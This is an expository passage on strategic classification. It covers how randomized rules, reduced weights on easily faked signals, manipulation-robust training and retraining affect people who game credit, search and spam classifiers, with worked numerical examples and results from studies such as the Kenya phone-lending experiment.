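Randomness may not help when manipulation is free. In *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) consider participants who can freely make any change within a permitted range, as in the usual model of attacks on image classifiers. They prove that if a lottery over rules makes no mistakes in this setting, each of its rules would make no mistakes alone. If an unqualified participant could get past one of the rules, they could freely make the same change under the lottery and have some chance of success, so the lottery would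 not be perfect. But when no rule or lottery can be perfect, Sundaram and colleagues show that a lottery can still beat every fixed linear rule, even with free manipulation.

### Revealing the draw

In the lottery over cutoffs, applicants must not learn their cutoff before they submit, because anyone up to five points below it would raise their score to meet it. But designers who are still learning which rule to use can do better by revealing the draw. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) study a designer who judges participants one at a time while an opponent chooses who comes next. The opponent knows the designer's odds but not the draw.

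If participants also respond only to the odds of each rule being drawn, the designer's mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule may grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Hutton and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Ahmadi and colleagues. If the designer announces the drawn rule before each participant responds, the extra mistakes need only grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds lead to about twice as many extra mistakes.

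Here, randomness stops the opponent from sending a participant whom the designer is certain to misjudge. In one of the algorithms, the designer also occasionally announces a rule that accepts everyone. This lets in some unqualified participants, but it gives nobody a reason to manipulate, so the designer sees a participant's true features and can test all the candidate rules on them. When one of the candidate rules is perfect, however, randomness helps mainly in short runs. Hutton and colleagues prove that over long runs, randomized methods face the same minimum number of mistakes as deterministic methods, up to a constant factor.

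### Random weights and attitudes to risk

A search engine or marketplace could also randomize the weight it gives to a signal. In the recurring linear model, this does only harm if participants are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about their average result and not about how much it varies. They inflate the signal in proportion to the average weight. If *b* now stands for that average and *v* for the variance of the weight around it, the loss becomes

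**Loss = (1 − *b*)² + *kb*⁴ + *v*(1 + *kb*²)**

The first two terms are the loss from publishing a fixed weight of *b*, and the last is the loss added by randomness. Suppose *k* = 1 and the designer replaces a published weight of 0.5 with a weight of 0 or 1, each equally likely. The average is still 0.5, so participants manipulate as much as before, but the loss doubles from 0.31 to 0.63. This holds even if the designer refits the constant after each draw.

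The lottery over cutoffs helped because a small change in score can change the outcome under a fixed cutoff, and randomizing the cutoff made the expected outcome change gradually with the score. Under a linear rule, the outcome already changes gradually, so there is no jump to smooth out.

Risk-averse participants, who would accept a lower average reward if it were more predictable, respond differently. The idea that uncertainty encourages balanced effort goes back to at least 1830, when the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this is right. In their model, an employer wants effort on two tasks, and only the worker knows which task is easier for them. If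 the pay scheme is linear and published, no menu of contracts can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

Suppose the employer tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which of two tasks pays 10 per unit and which pays 2. A worker who produced 8 units on the easier task and 2 on the harder one earns either 84 or 36. A worker who produced 5 of each earns 60 for certain. Average pay is 60 in both cases, so a risk-neutral worker still concentrates on the easier task. A risk-averse worker has a reason to spread the effort, because equal output on both tasks guarantees the 60.

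This works only if the two pay rates are far enough apart. If the harder task takes twice as much effort per unit, the lower rate has to be less than half the higher one. The employer also has to pay workers extra for the remaining risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published scheme is better if the employer already knows which task is easier, if both tasks are equally easy and their measurement errors are not perfectly correlated, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. The random scheme is better in some other cases, such as when the worker's private preference for one task is slight. It can then bring the employer nearly as much as knowing the preference would.

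This condition on risk makes the method a poor fit for large-scale spam. An operator with thousands of websites cares mostly about their average performance. Even a single site may appear in thousands of searches a day, so if the search engine draws new weights for each search, the site's traffic will be close to the average. The search engine would have to keep the same weights for weeks to create much risk, and that risk would affect small honest businesses at least as much as spammers.

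### Switching between two filters

Security researchers have considered randomization as a defense against attackers who reverse-engineer a filter from its past decisions. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) ask how a defender with two classifiers should divide its decisions between them. They find that in most cases the defender should either use each classifier half the time or not randomize at all.

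Uniform randomization, where the defender uses each of two classifiers equally often, is best against targeted attacks because the attacker will always aim at whichever classifier the defender uses more. In a targeted attack, someone crafts an input to get past one particular classifier. The attack succeeds if the defender uses that classifier. If the defender uses the other, the attack fails only if the two disagree about the input.

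But the benefit can be small. If the classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs, a 50/50 lottery between them lowers the attack's success rate from 100% to 90%. Good classifiers rarely disagree, because both are usually right. Two classifiers that are each wrong 5% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li point out that this reasoning seems to favor mixing two bad classifiers that are as different as possible. They reject that advice because the model of targeted attacks behind it leaves out mistakes on ordinary inputs.

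The defender should usually use the more accurate classifier against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without much selection. In tests on spam filters trained with emails from the energy company Enron, switching between two filters that used different features made them harder to copy, but this advantage shrank as the filters got more training data and became more alike. The theory covers only two classifiers, and real attacks often fall between the two types.

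### Misleading changes in rank

Search engines could use uncertainty to catch manipulators as well as deter them. Google patented such a method, based on an application first filed in 2005. Normally, a page that gains links rises as soon as the search engine recalculates its rank, so a spammer can see that the links worked. The patented method inserts a "rank transition" between the old rank and the new one. During this transition, the page may rise slowly over about 70 days, fall for about 20 days before rising to its new position, or move at random.

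The search engine then watches how the page's owner reacts. A spammer who sees no improvement may add more links or keywords, and one who sees a drop may remove the changes. If a page's links and text keep changing when the search engine artificially moves its rank, that is evidence of manipulation. The search engine can then give the suspicious page larger rank changes and more noise to provoke a further reaction. Once it decides the page is spam, it can ignore the links or lower the page's rank.

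A patent doesn't prove that a company uses the method, but the publication of this one unsettled people who optimize websites for a living. In the comments on Search Engine Land's *Patent*, one reader wondered whether Google had sent a warning email about suspicious links to test who would start removing them.

Spammers who know about the method can make one change, wait more than 70 days, and avoid reacting to anything in between. But they then learn much more slowly what works, which helps a search engine that revises its formula often. The method also harms users and honest publishers. A page that has really improved stays ranked too low for weeks, and its owner may see traffic fall and innocently undo the improvement, which the system treats as a sign of spam.

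The harm from randomizing the order of results is easier to measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of users click the first result and 15% the second, and that a click is worth 1 on the better page and 0.6 on the other. Randomly swapping the two in one search out of ten lowers the average value to users by about 1.5%. It also narrows the gap in clicks between the two places from 15 percentage points to 12, so the reward for overtaking the page above falls by a fifth. The tradeoff looks good in this case, but the loss to users rises to 5% if the second page is worthless spam. Random exposure for pages far down the list would be worse, because every extra page a spammer creates would have its own chance of being shown.

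Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland proved in 2017 that ranking pages by their estimated relevance, the standard principle in search, can be suboptimal when authors rewrite pages to compete for rank. In some of their models, adding randomness to the ranking leaves users better off overall. It is still unclear whether this would hold for a real search engine, where authors differ in skill and can easily create new pages. The answer depends on how much the randomness would reduce manipulation relative to the relevance users lose.

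## Giving less weight to signals that are easy to fake

A designer can also keep the rule public and fixed, but make it respond less to signals that people can fake. A search engine, for example, might give less weight to the keywords on a page. In the recurring model, halving a published weight cut the loss from 1 to 0.31. Frankel and Kartik conclude that the weight should be lower than the data seem to justify, even when the data already include the effects of manipulation.

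### The best weight in the model

Suppose again that *k* = 1 and that participants know the rule, so that *b* = *β*. The naive weight of 1 works badly, so the designer collects new data and runs a regression of quality on the signal. The signal now has a variance of 1 + *kb*², of which 1 comes from quality, and the regression gives a weight of

***β* = 1/(1 + *kb*²)**

This is 0.5 if participants believe the weight is 1. But if the designer adopts 0.5, participants manipulate less, the signal becomes more informative, and a new regression gives 0.8. The regression confirms the weight already in use only if *b* = *β*, which means that

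***kβ*³ + *β* − 1 = 0**

With *k* = 1, the solution is about 0.68 and the loss is 0.318. Frankel and Kartik call this solution a fixed point, and a designer who keeps updating the rule may end up there.

At the fixed point, the designer makes the best possible use of the data, given how participants behave. But they behave that way because of the weight. A designer who takes this into account replaces *b* with *β* before minimizing the loss, which becomes (1 − *β*)² + *kβ*⁴. Setting its derivative to zero gives

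**2*kβ*³ + *β* − 1 = 0**

The only difference is the 2, which appears because a higher weight both lets more of the existing noise into the decision and leads participants to create more noise. The regression includes only the first effect, and the two effects are equally large at *b* = *β*. With *k* = 1, the best weight is about 0.59 and the loss is 0.289.

| Manipulability *k* | Naive loss | Fixed-point weight | Loss | Best committed weight | Loss |
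|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.078 | 0.87 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.607 | 0.32 | 0.567 |

Frankel and Kartik split the loss into two parts to explain why cutting the weight slightly below the fixed point always helps. One part comes from what the signal can't reveal about quality, and the other from using the signal differently than a regression would. The second part is zero at the fixed point, so it grows very slowly at first as the designer moves away. Cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.66 raises the second part by only 0.002, while the first part falls by 0.014 because participants manipulate less.

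Most of the improvement comes from abandoning the naive weight. When *k* = 1, moving from the fixed point (0.68) to the best weight (0.59) reduces the loss by another 9%. The designer can get some of this reduction without knowing *k* exactly, because any weight between about 0.49 and 0.68 does at least as well as the fixed point. Participants also benefit, because they spend about a quarter less on manipulation at the best weight than at the fixed point.

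Lowering the weight protects against manipulation but increases the loss when nobody manipulates the signal. In that case, the loss is 0.168 at the best committed weight of 0.59, 0.101 at the fixed point, and 0 under the naive rule. If the designer thinks that either everyone will learn the rule and respond to it or nobody will, a weight of 0.59 beats the naive rule when the chance of manipulation is above about 19%.

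### Resisting the update

The committed rule looks like a mistake once it is in use. When participants respond to a weight of 0.59, a regression on the resulting data gives 0.74. If the designer switches to 0.74, the loss falls at first, from 0.289 to 0.258, because participants are still responding to the old weight. An engineer who tests the change on last month's data will therefore see only an improvement. Once participants learn the new weight, the loss rises to 0.370, which is worse than at the fixed point.

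The designer of a lottery over cutoffs is similarly tempted to abandon the rule after participants have submitted honest signals. With reduced weights, the temptation returns every time someone refits the model, so the designer has to judge a proposed weight by its strategic error rather than its fit to recent data.

Competition makes it harder to commit to a lower weight. Suppose many banks use the same credit data, all at the fixed-point weight of 0.68, and borrowers respond to the prevailing market weight. If one small bank cuts its weight to 0.59, borrowers manipulate as much as before, and the bank's own loss rises from 0.318 to 0.330. If all the banks cut their weights together, each has a loss of 0.289, but any one of them could then reduce its loss to 0.258 by raising its weight to 0.74. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to settle at the fixed point. They suggest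 that government intervention could improve accuracy, and note that colluding firms would also want to lower the weight. A dominant search engine can commit more easily because websites adjust to its rule in particular.

A signal can also become less reliable for its existing users when more people start using it, because this can raise the stakes for the people being judged. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, find that higher stakes make people's actions reveal more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would have done otherwise.

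### Several signals and a single score

Most designers have several signals and can shift weight between them. Credit scores use both the age of a borrower's accounts and credit utilization, the share of available credit in use. Borrowers can lower their utilization by spreading the same spending over more cards, but they can't quickly build a long credit history. Frankel and Kartik's argument is a reason to put relatively more weight on account age than a regression would.

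*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the model to several signals and adds an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, that combines the signals into one number for a lender. The lender can't commit to a weighting in advance, so if it sees all the signals, it will use them in whatever way best fits the data, which leads back to the fixed point. It can't undo the intermediary's weights if it sees only the score.

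The lender must still be willing to follow the intermediary's score. If the intermediary underweighted every signal, the lender would notice that borrowers' quality varied more than their scores did and would scale the scores up. The score therefore has to be right on average, so the intermediary must overweight some signals to make up for underweighting others. It can't do this with only one signal, and in Ball's linear model a score then does no better than showing the lender the signal itself.

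In Ball's main example, two signals are equally informative before anyone manipulates them. Suppose that people's skill at faking the second signal varies twice as much as their skill at faking the first. Solving Ball's equations for this case gives the following weights and losses:

| Rule | Weight on first signal | Weight on second signal | Loss after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from clean data | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
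| Lender sees both signals | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender commits to its own rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

A lender who could see both signals after people had responded to the best score would prefer weights of about 0.33 and 0.29. But hiding the weights helps very little here. The loss would be 0.333 with no manipulation, so even a lender with full power to commit removes only a small part of the harm that remains after adjusting to manipulation.

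Ball also finds that if a signal is very informative when nobody fakes it, the best score sets its weight further below what the lender would choose. An informative signal gets a large weight, which encourages a lot of manipulation, so reducing that weight helps more. Its weight is still higher than that of a less informative signal that is equally easy to fake.

Ball's model has a single intermediary. He considers this a reasonable approximation of the American credit-scoring market, where he puts FICO's share at 90%. He leaves open whether competing scoring companies could keep any of the advantage.

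### Ordinary regularization can keep the wrong signal

Machine learning engineers already use regularization, which shrinks a model's weights to keep it from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A common method, LASSO, penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and often sets some weights to zero. The penalty doesn't depend on how easy a signal is to fake.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) includes a simulation in which LASSO drops the wrong signal. Two unrelated signals have true weights of 1.4 and 1, but the first is eight times easier to fake. LASSO takes the same amount off both weights, so once it has taken off 1, the rule no longer uses the signal that is hard to fake and still gives the easy one a weight of 0.4.

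Another of their simulations, chosen to show how badly standard methods can fail, has one highly predictive signal that is easy to fake and two weak ones that are harder to fake. An ordinary regression gives the first signal a weight of 3.04. Its average squared error is 0.27 on clean data and 3,961 after the simulated people change their signals in response. A strategy-robust rule cuts that weight to 0.50 and raises the second signal's weight from 0.06 to 0.54. Its error is 9.2 on clean data and 1.9 after people respond. This rule was calculated from everyone's actual manipulation costs, which a real designer would have to estimate.

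Regularization offers some protection if all signals are equally easy to fake. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study this case in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, assuming that the cost of faking a signal rises with the square of the change. The total inflation in a person's score is then proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which ridge regression, another common method, penalizes.

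In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, manipulation is equally hard for everyone, and the designer knows how hard it is. The designer could therefore remove the inflation in people's signals by subtracting a constant, without changing the weights. Shrinking the weights would still reduce what people waste on manipulation, but Hennessy and Goodhart prove that a designer who cares only about accuracy shrinks them less than would be best for society.

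### When a lower weight is the wrong answer

Manipulation can be informative if better participants find it easier. In the economist Michael Spence's model of education, able workers find schooling easier, so they get more of it, and employers can infer ability from schooling even if it teaches nothing. If skill at manipulation rises exactly in step with quality in the recurring model, and *k* = 1, each extra unit of quality adds 1 + *b* units to the signal, where *b* is the weight. A weight of 0.618 converts that increase back into exactly one unit, since 0.618 × 1.618 = 1, and the loss is zero. A regression gives the same weight, so the designer gains nothing by committing to a lower one.

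If the worst participants are the best at faking, commitment can matter far more than in the table above. Frankel and Kartik show that when skill at faking and quality are almost perfectly opposed and *k* is just above 1/16, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the signal, while the best committed rule is almost perfect. The fixed-point weight is then about 4, which leads bad participants to inflate their signals so much that everyone looks nearly the same. The best weight is about 2. It still exceeds the naive weight of 1 because the designer has to stretch out differences that manipulation has compressed.

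A designer may also value the skill itself. An employer might want people who prepare well for tests, because they may also prepare well for work. Frankel and Kartik find that the best weight is above the fixed point if this skill is unrelated to the quality in question and matters enough to the designer. With *m* = 1, this happens when the skill makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to predict. The best weight can also be above the fixed point if effort is productive, as when students learn by studying for an exam, because a higher weight encourages more effort.

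The case for a lower weight also depends on people differing in how well they can fake the signal. If everyone is equally good at it, *k* is 0 in the recurring model and full weight is best. Sometimes a designer can make people's behavior more alike by raising the weight. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennessy, 2024) studies borrowers who either inflate a figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faking adds 1 to the signal and costs different people between 0 and 0.8. At a weight of 0.5, only those with costs below 0.5 fake it, and the lender can't tell who they are. At a weight of 1, everyone fakes it, so the lender can subtract 1 from every signal and get accurate scores, but borrowers have spent an average of 0.4 each for no benefit. Gamba and Hennessy find that when the signal is highly predictive, the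 best weight can be higher than the one from clean data. When they assume that costs rise gradually with the amount of manipulation, the committed rule and the fixed point are numerically similar.

Equal costs don't make a heavy weight safe if the signal has a maximum. Suppose half of all sellers are good and have five stars, and any bad seller can buy five stars at a cost of 0.3. The designer wants to score good sellers 1 and bad ones 0. If the designer gives five-star sellers 1 and the rest 0, every bad seller buys stars and the average squared error is 0.5. A designer who accounts for this cheating will give five-star sellers 0.5 and anyone else 0. Buying stars is still worthwhile, so the stars don't distinguish good sellers from bad, and the error is 0.25. Frankel and Kartik propose making the gap between the two scores no larger than the cost of cheating, for example by giving five-star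 sellers 0.65 and the rest 0.35. Bad sellers then gain nothing by buying stars, and the error falls to about 0.12. The designer has to keep scoring good sellers 0.65 even though the stars now identify them exactly.

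## Training a rule on measured costs of manipulation

The best weights in the previous section all depended on how hard each signal is to fake. A designer who can measure that difficulty can use it in training. Ordinary training selects the rule with the smallest error on the data people have supplied. In strategy-robust training, the designer first predicts how each person in the data would change their signals in response to each candidate rule, then measures the rule's error on the changed signals.

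### Predicting the response during training

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, work this out for linear rules. Let *xᵢ* be the list of signals that person *i* would show with nothing at stake, and let the decision be *α* + *β′x*, a constant plus a weighted sum of the signals. Changing the signals from *xᵢ* to *x* costs the person ½(*x* − *xᵢ*)′*Cᵢ*(*x* − *xᵢ*). The matrix *Cᵢ* is a table of costs. Its diagonal entries give the difficulty of changing each signal, and the others show whether changing one signal makes another easier or harder to change. A person who wants the highest decision, net of these costs, will move to

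***xᵢ*\* = *xᵢ* + *Cᵢ*⁻¹*β***

If the signals don't affect one another's costs, each one shifts by its weight divided by its cost. The recurring model is the case with a single signal, where the inverse cost is *mγ*. Training then picks the *α* and *β* that minimize the average of

**[*yᵢ* − *α* − *β′*(*xᵢ* + *Cᵢ*⁻¹*β*)]²**

where *yᵢ* is the right decision for person *i*, which manipulation does not change. An ordinary regression would leave out the term *Cᵢ*⁻¹*β*. Including it makes the designer pay, during training, for the manipulation that each weight would provoke. Designers rarely know the costs of each individual, so Björkegren and his co-authors draw plausible values from an estimated distribution and average over them.

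Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for accept-or-reject rules when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of moving from *x* to *x′* is *c*₂(*x′*) − *c*₁(*x*), or zero if that is negative. Books fit this description because a family pays for the books it lacks. Spam also fits if each message has some value to the spammer and removing a link to malware loses part of that value.

With separable costs, everyone who wants to be accepted will aim for the lowest-cost set of signals that the rule accepts. The designer can therefore replace any rule with a cutoff on *c*₂ without changing who is accepted. Acceptance is worth 2, so a cutoff of *s* admits the people whose *c*₁ is above *s* − 2. With 1,000 labeled examples, at most 1,001 cutoffs give different results on the data. The algorithm tries them all and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

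Other costs can be described as the minimum of several separable costs, each of which needs its own cutoff. The algorithm then has to try every combination of cutoffs, about a million for two separable costs and 10¹⁵ for five. Hardt and colleagues proved that the general problem is intractable (unless P = NP) by turning a logic puzzle into a population where the designer can do better than rejecting everyone only if the puzzle has a solution. The result holds even if the designer knows everyone's correct label. But it applies only to getting extremely close to the best rule in a large population, and it doesn't rule out an efficient method that always comes within, say, one percentage point.

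Neural networks raise a different problem because they learn through small adjustments, guided by how the error changes with each weight. A person's best response to a cutoff can jump from doing nothing to moving all the way to the cutoff. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) replace the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve and find each person's best response through a series of easier approximations. The software can then calculate how the predicted response changes with the weights. Signals that people can change must enter the score linearly, unless the designer defines the costs in terms of the network's internal features, but other signals can pass through any kind of network.

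Simpler approximations can wrongly predict how people will respond to a rule, and a designer who trains on those predictions prepares for the wrong manipulation. In *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), gradient descent sometimes predicted that people would spend more than acceptance was worth. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) reports that a gradient method found only some of the people who could profitably game a rule.

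### The experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps and score applicants partly on how they use their phones. Bloomberg reported that a fraudster studied one lender's approvals for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to test strategy-robust rules in a similar setting. They built an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and installed it on the phones of 1,557 adults. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid participants according to traits that the app predicted.

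The researchers first measured how people used their phones without incentives, in control weeks when participants got the same payment whatever they did. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen reward for one behavior, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) Some participants faced deductions instead. Because behaviors and amounts were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute differences in phone use to the incentives and estimate the cost of changing about 60 behaviors.

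| Behavior | Estimated cost | Predicted weekly change for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Call with someone not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Each different person who texts the participant | 6.04 | 0.17 |

The last column is the inverse of the cost, which is in cents per squared action. Texts were the easiest to fake, and outgoing calls were easier than incoming ones. Averages and measures of variation were much harder to change. Adding a second to the average length of evening calls had an estimated cost of 19,761. Some of the underlying measurements are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra cent raised the number of texts sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1. People at the 90th percentile of skill found manipulation about twice as easy as those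 at the 10th.

For each of several traits, the researchers then trained one rule with LASSO, the standard method from the previous section, and one strategy-robust rule. Each rule used at most three behaviors so that people could read it on a small screen. To predict income, the LASSO rule added 0.63 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.40 for each text sent and added 0.07 for each text received. The robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call made but subtracted only 0.11 for each text sent. It ignored texts received and subtracted 0.12 for each text sent or received in the evening, a behavior that was somewhat harder to fake.

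In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the trait, the type of rule and whether participants could see it. Those who could see the rule got its weights and a calculator showing what different behavior would earn. The researchers used the participant's actual trait to decide what the app should have paid, and measured how far the payments were from that amount. The online appendix that Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) published for *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives these errors across all eight traits, with standard errors in parentheses:

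| Condition | LASSO rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no incentive | $3.66 (0.02) | $3.73 (0.02) |
| Incentive, rule secret | $3.78 (0.09) | $3.71 (0.06) |
| Incentive, rule published | $4.64 (0.16) | $4.13 (0.10) |

Publishing the LASSO rules increased their error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Published robust rules had 9.3% more error than secret LASSO rules (standard error 4.2 points) and about 11% more than secret robust rules. Among published rules, the robust ones had an error 51 cents lower than the LASSO ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily have been due to chance.

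This is rare evidence from real people with money at stake, but it probably overstates the benefit for a typical trait. Björkegren and colleagues chose traits partly because the two methods gave sufficiently different rules, and they acknowledge that this favors traits whose rules are sensitive to manipulation. The phone data also predicted little. Behavior explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error in the table would remain even if nobody manipulated anything.

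### When the assumed costs are wrong

The cost model greatly overestimated how much manipulation would harm the LASSO rules. It predicted an error of $7.81 once the rules were public, but the actual error was $4.64. For the robust rules, it predicted $4.03, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, and that designers may not need precise cost estimates to do this.

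The table shows how much precision matters in the recurring model. It gives the loss when a designer publishes the best weight for one level of manipulability *k* but the true level is different.

| True *k* | Weight chosen for *k* = 0.1 | Weight chosen for *k* = 1 | Weight chosen for *k* = 10 | Naive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 1 |
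| 10 | 5.72 | 1.38 | 0.57 | 10 |

When *k* is 1, a designer who is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction still does much better than the naive rule. But underestimating manipulation is more dangerous than overestimating it. Ignoring the signal gives a loss of 1, which limits the damage from excessive caution, while relying on an easily faked signal can lead to a far greater loss.

Levanon and Rosenfeld suggest that a designer who is unsure of the costs should list the plausible ones and choose the rule with the best worst-case result across them. In the recurring model, the worst case is always the highest *k* on the list, so a designer who thinks *k* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 would use a weight of 0.32. The loss could not exceed 0.57, but if the signal turned out to be hard to fake, the loss would be 0.46 instead of 0.07.

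Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than running an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The correlation between the guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. Across the main behaviors, the highest measured cost was about 100 times the lowest, while the highest guess was about 1.5 times the lowest. Using the guesses would still have reduced the predicted error of a published income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, compared with $3.59 for measured costs, but the guesses made no difference for intelligence.

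A designer could also drop the signals that are easiest to fake and train normally on the rest. When the researchers simulated this by removing the half that was easier to fake, the predicted error for income was $3.60, almost as low as with the full method. For intelligence it was $4.99, slightly higher than with LASSO or the robust rule. Dropping signals may be good enough in some cases, though the researchers used their cost estimates to decide which ones to drop.

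Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They estimated what each change would cost a spammer in lost revenue, then varied the amount of gaming to allow for mistakes in the estimates. Their rule beat a standard classifier even when the estimates were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming. Mixtures of the two were often both accurate and resistant to manipulation.

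### When people don't respond as predicted

A designer may know the costs but misjudge how people will weigh them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers people who dislike losses more than they value equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overestimate small chances of success. The paper distinguishes over-defense, which guards against manipulation that doesn't happen and leads to wrongful rejections, from under-defense, which fails to guard against people who manipulate more than a rational person would.

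The school's threshold of 140, which allows for each family buying up to 39 books, can lead to over-defense. If families feel each unit of cost as 2.25 units, the level of loss aversion that Lv and colleagues use, they will buy at most 17 books. The school will then reject every family that starts with 101 to 122 books, though all of them are qualified. A threshold of 118 would accept all the qualified families and no others.

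Lv and colleagues trained rules on six datasets, assuming rational participants, then tested the rules on simulated participants with these biases. Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points lower than with rational participants. On the credit data, it fell from 76.1% to 69.5%. A rule trained to expect the biases reached 82.4% with biased participants and 77.0% with rational ones. But the same psychological theory shaped both the training and the simulated behavior, so the results show how much a wrong assumption could reduce accuracy but are not evidence of how real applicants behave.

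In the Kenyan data, participants' behavior changed on average roughly in proportion to the size of the reward, as the model assumed. They seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards, although loss aversion would suggest the opposite. Few participants faced deductions, so this finding is uncertain.

### The burden on qualified people

Strategy-robust training usually counts only the designer's errors. It leaves out the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted, which Milli and colleagues call social burden. Suppose that families in the school example are evenly spread between 1 and 200 books. A threshold of 140 makes no mistakes, but its social burden is 0.39. Lowering the threshold to 130 would reduce the burden to 0.22 but wrongly admit families with 91 to 100 books, who are 5% of the population.

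Levanon and Rosenfeld let the designer make this tradeoff during training by adding a penalty for harm to participants. They report that a small loss of accuracy can bring large social benefits, because designers and participants don't have entirely opposite interests. Both gain, for instance, when a qualified applicant can get accepted with little effort or expense.

A single rule has a further problem when manipulation is harder for some groups. Suppose half the families in the school example pay 0.05 for a book and the rest pay 0.10, perhaps because they live far from a bookshop. The second group will buy at most 19 books. A threshold of 140 is right for the first group, but it wrongly rejects families in the second group who start with 101 to 120. Lowering the threshold to 120 corrects this but admits unqualified families from the first group who start with 81 to 100. Any threshold in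 between leads to both kinds of error, and both favor the group with lower costs.

Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied such differences in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019) and showed that classifiers can impose unequal costs on different groups. A separate threshold for each group would remove the errors in the school example, but the school would have to know each family's group, and the law might not allow it to treat the groups differently. Families who only just qualified would still spend nearly as much on books as admission was worth.

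### Rewarding changes that improve the outcome

A designer can try to reward the changes that Miller and colleagues call improvement, instead of guarding against every change in a signal. For example, a school could reward reading rather than book ownership. In 2019, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan asked how a designer can choose a rule that leads people to put effort into something worthwhile.

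Suppose that an hour of studying raises a student's exam and homework marks by 1 point each, while an hour of copying raises the homework mark by 3. If the two marks count equally, copying raises the overall grade more. If the exam counts for more than twice as much as the homework, studying does. The teacher can therefore make studying the better choice by changing the weights, without dropping homework or detecting copying. But suppose that an hour spent buying leaked answers raises both marks by 2. No choice of weights then makes studying the best option, because leaked answers raise both marks more than studying does.

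In the thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, Naggita (2026) studies people who can both game a rule and improve. Naggita looks for ways to penalize gaming, reward improvement, and set targets that people can reach.

Besides the cost of changing each signal, designers need to know whether changing it improves the outcome they care about. The random rewards in Kenya showed how easily people could send more texts, but not whether sending them would make anyone richer. A lender that wanted to reward improvement would have to vary its incentives at random, then wait to see whether the borrowers who responded became more likely to repay. Many of the most useful signals would probably fail this test. Frequent calls may help to identify people with higher incomes, but paying people to make more calls is unlikely to raise their incomes.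 A lender that used only signals that affect repayment might therefore have to give up much of the information that makes phone data useful.

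## Retraining on manipulated examples

A designer who can't measure how much effort or money manipulation takes can still learn from manipulated examples. One way is to put a rule into use, collect the data participants produce in response, and refit the rule at regular intervals. This periodic retraining covers only the tricks people already use, and each new rule changes what they do next. Another way is adversarial training, in which the designer's software searches for the most damaging changes to each training example and trains on those before any participant has tried them.

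### When the weights settle

In the recurring model, when participants know the current weight *β*, a new regression gives a weight of 1/(1 + *kβ*²). With *k* = 1, repeated regressions converge to the fixed point of 0.68. With *k* = 9 and a naive starting weight of 1, the next weights are 0.10, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and they eventually alternate between about 0.87 and 0.13. The heavy weight leads to so much manipulation that the next regression gives the signal little weight. Participants then have little reason to fake the signal, so it becomes informative again and the following regression restores the heavy weight.

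| Stage of the cycle (*k* = 9) | Actual weight | Believed weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer has just raised the weight | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Participants have caught up | 0.87 | 0.87 | 5.24 |
| Designer has just cut the weight | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
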